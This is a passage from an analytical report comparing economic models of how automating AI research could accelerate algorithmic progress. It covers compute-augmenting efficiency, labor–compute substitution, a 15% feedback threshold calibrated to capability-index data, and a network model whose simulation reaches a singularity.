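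Another of their adjustments is also relevant to η. Labs have kept moving to larger hardware, where researchers could find algorithms that nobody had looked for at that scale. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's data. They multiply the returns by 9/16, which gives 1.7, and subtract 0.5 because they expect good ideas to become scarcer before full automation. The ratio 9/16, about 0.56, compares progress at a fixed capability with progress measured across growing scales, so it is also a crude estimate of η, not far above 0.44.

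Some of the evidence for the initial speedup comes from interviews with AI researchers for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The researchers thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. Under Cobb–Douglas, that implies a compute share of 0.22 if λ is 1, or 0.37 if λ is 0.6. In company accounts, the share is between 0.59 and 0.87. If the researchers are right, labs are much further below their ceilings than their budgets suggest. But the researchers may have been thinking of their own projects rather than the whole lab.

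Forethought also tested a version in which the lab must retrain its models faster whenever progress speeds up, so it uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models. This barely changes the chance of three years' progress in one year, which is 57% with retraining and 56% without. In a third version, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. That version also assumes higher returns and a more distant limit, so the gradual start is probably not the cause of the increase.

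### Coding labor, taste and experiments

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and superintelligence. The group now expects fully automated coding about three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because it expects AI to speed up research less before then.

This model treats labor and compute as mild complements. Its basic quantity is experiment throughput, the rate at which a lab gets experiments done:

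X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

L here is coding labor only. The exponents give each input diminishing returns, so doubling both inputs less than doubles throughput. They also make raw compute and raw labor slightly easier to substitute than ρ alone implies. Their elasticity of substitution is between 0.91 and 0.93, whereas ρ = −0.155 would normally give 0.87.

If the two terms start out equal, unlimited coding labor would raise throughput 87-fold. But the exponent on labor makes throughput approach that ceiling very slowly. A thousandfold increase in coding labor raises throughput about 4.5-fold, compared with 13-fold if the exponent were 1. In this model, crowding among coders limits research long before a shortage of chips does.

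K has no efficiency multiplier in the throughput formula. If algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed per experiment, with η at 0.44, each tenfold gain in A would raise the throughput ceiling about 1.9-fold. The effect would be small while coding labor is scarce, so it should affect the speed of progress after full coding automation more than the date of that automation.

The model may capture part of what A_K describes through research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, which it keeps separate from coding. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. Taste multiplies what a lab learns from its experiments, so it raises the ceiling on research in proportion. At that ceiling, a tenfold gain in taste helps more than a tenfold gain in A_K, which raises throughput only 4.5-fold because of the exponent on compute.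 Because taste is separate from coding, better AI judgment can keep speeding up research after extra coders have become nearly useless.

### Experiments as an outside input

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity of substitution. Their model with bottlenecks can be written as

dA/dt = f(A, C, H, K_inf, K), with C = g(A, T, D)

where C is AI capability, T is training compute and D is data. They leave the form of f open, because in their view nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough to write it down. The model needs only the current strength of each link, meaning the percentage change in one variable when another rises by 1%. With hardware, staff and data fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates if the direct effect of A on new progress, plus its indirect effect through capability, exceeds 1.

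The model treats experiment compute as an external input that does not depend on A. If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, the model can capture that gain only in the direct effect of A, which also includes the effect of past ideas on new ones. How easily labor can substitute for compute determines how fast the indirect effect of A weakens as experiments become the scarce input.

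The direct effect should strengthen at the same time, because savings on experiments matter more as compute's share rises. The next table separates these effects for a CES lab with φ = 0.2, λ = 1 and AI labor that grows in proportion to A. The second row shows the lab with a thousand times today's labor at ρ = −0.4.

| Compute share | Indirect effect, through AI labor | Direct effect, η = 0 | Direct effect, η = 0.44 | Total, η = 0 | Total, η = 0.44 |
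|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

As labor becomes abundant, the indirect effect falls by 0.44 and the direct effect rises by 0.19. A forecaster who weakens the first link to account for scarce experiments but keeps the second constant will therefore expect too sharp a slowdown.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second stock of technology, the efficiency with which a lab runs trained models. It multiplies only inference compute, so it is a form of A_L. The new loop can cause a lab to accelerate when the main loop alone is too weak. A third stock that multiplies K could similarly represent efficiency in running experiments.

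### The 15% threshold

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single measure of research effort. This assumes that existing algorithms affect the productivity of all three inputs in the same way. The assumption lets them use the history of human research to predict what AI researchers will do, but it excludes algorithms that help one input more than another.

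Research then accelerates if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the returns to research, which they put at about 1. The second is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Across published models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The third is the increase in research effort from one more index point, which must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

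A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 index points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%, which with returns of 1 is just enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

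They infer the actual figure from reports of how much AI helps engineers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineering productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff more recently reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point.

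Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. It also applies to human tasks, while research requires experiments as well. If labor and compute have equal shares, a fourfold gain in labor doubles research effort at σ = 1 and raises it 1.8-fold at ρ = −0.4. This reduces the 9% to about 4%. But they note that a point on the index seems to be worth more as models improve, so an average over the past two years may understate the current value.

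Cunningham and colleagues also offer a second way to estimate this figure, based on spending. An older study of the trade-off between training and running models implies that one index point is worth 16–35% more AI labor. Multiplying that gain (0.15 to 0.3 in logarithms) by AI labor's share of research spending gives roughly the effect on research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, AI labor would have to make up about half of research spending at the top of the range, and no share would be enough at the bottom. They think the actual share is still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

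Including A_K would change the threshold only modestly. Suppose η is 0.44 and compute's share was 0.5 when the returns were measured. If that share stays at 0.5, the threshold remains 15%, because the measured returns already include the savings on experiments. If labor and compute are complements and abundant AI labor pushes compute's share to 0.9, the threshold drops to about 13%. But AI labor would then account for at most a tenth of spending, and each index point would add no more than 3% to research effort, so even the lower threshold would be much harder to reach.

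In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain step. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore rough evidence that the feedback has been too weak so far, but it is much less informative about next year.

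### Research sectors that feed one another

The models above mostly follow one stock of algorithms. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead model a network of research sectors. Progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. They derive a condition under which these two feedbacks overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

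The condition uses a matrix, a table with one row and one column for each stock that research or investment builds up. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, each entry gives the percentage rise in new progress in one stock when another stock grows by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each round of feedback multiplies a small gain once the gain has spread throughout the network.

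A small example uses Davidson's two technologies from the forum exchange, A_K for experiments and A_L for AI labor, with φ_K = 0, φ_L = 0.2, λ = 1 and equal shares for compute and labor.

| A 1% rise in | Effect on new progress in A_K | Effect on new progress in A_L |
|---|---|---|
| A_K | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A_L | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Neither sector could accelerate alone, because each sector's effect on itself is below 1 (0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other). Together they have a dominant eigenvalue of 1.11, so both accelerate. Cheaper experiments help researchers find ways to make AI labor cheaper, and cheaper labor helps them improve experiments.

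In this two-sector case, the eigenvalue condition reduces to a simple average. As long as neither sector accelerates by itself, the pair accelerates when

s_K × λ/(1−φ_K) + (1−s_K) × λ/(1−φ_L) > 1

Each fraction is the returns to research in one sector, here 1 for experiments and 1.25 for labor, so the average is 1.125. If ideas for experiments that use less compute run out faster, with φ_K at −0.82 (a pass-through of 0.44), the returns in that sector are 0.55. The average then falls to 0.90 and progress slows.

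The elasticity affects a network model through these shares, which change as the inputs grow. A network that passes the test today can therefore fail it later.

In a simple simulation calibrated to AI trends, Davidson and colleagues automate software research completely and other research sectors by 5%. The model then reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

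This forecast differs from Forethought's in more than its mathematics, because output can pay for more research, including more chips. Suppose labor is unlimited, labor and compute are complements, and research compute keeps growing. The growth rate of A then settles at

λ × (growth rate of K) / (1 − φ − λη)

as long as the denominator is positive. With φ = 0.2, λ = 1 and research compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's AI chips, algorithms would improve 4.4-fold a year at η = 0. With η at 0.44, they would improve about 28-fold a year. On fixed hardware, progress in both labs would eventually slow down. Once K grows, a pass-through too low to sustain an explosion can still make a very large difference to the pace, because every new chip also speeds up the work of making experiments cheaper.

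Cunningham and colleagues include similar economic loops in an extended version of their model, with separate routes through training compute, data, experiments and inference. They leave these loops out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower than the software loop.

### The assumptions compared

The last column gives the effect of adding compute-augmenting progress where a model lacks a separate term for it.

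| Model | What stays fixed or comes from outside | Where cheaper experiments enter | Labor–compute substitution | Headline result | Effect of a separate A_K term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | All compute | Partly inside the estimated returns | σ = 1 | About 60% chance of over three years' progress in one | At ρ = −0.2, raises first-year progress from 1.8 to 2.8 years if η = 0.44 |
| AI Futures Project | Division of compute among uses | No multiplier on compute; better taste has a similar effect | ρ = −0.155, with diminishing returns to each input | Full coding automation three to five years later than in its earlier model | Nearly doubles the throughput ceiling per tenfold gain in A if η = 0.44 |
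| Cunningham and colleagues | Hardware, staff and data | Inside the direct effect of A on new progress | Left open; sets how fast the payoff to capability falls | 15% more research effort per index point needed, about 9% inferred | Lowers the threshold to about 13% if compute's share reaches 0.9 and η = 0.44 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Less than in the others, since output finances research | Could form a sector of the network | Allows bottlenecks | Singularity within six years in a simple simulation | Adds a feedback loop whose strength depends on the returns to improving experiments |
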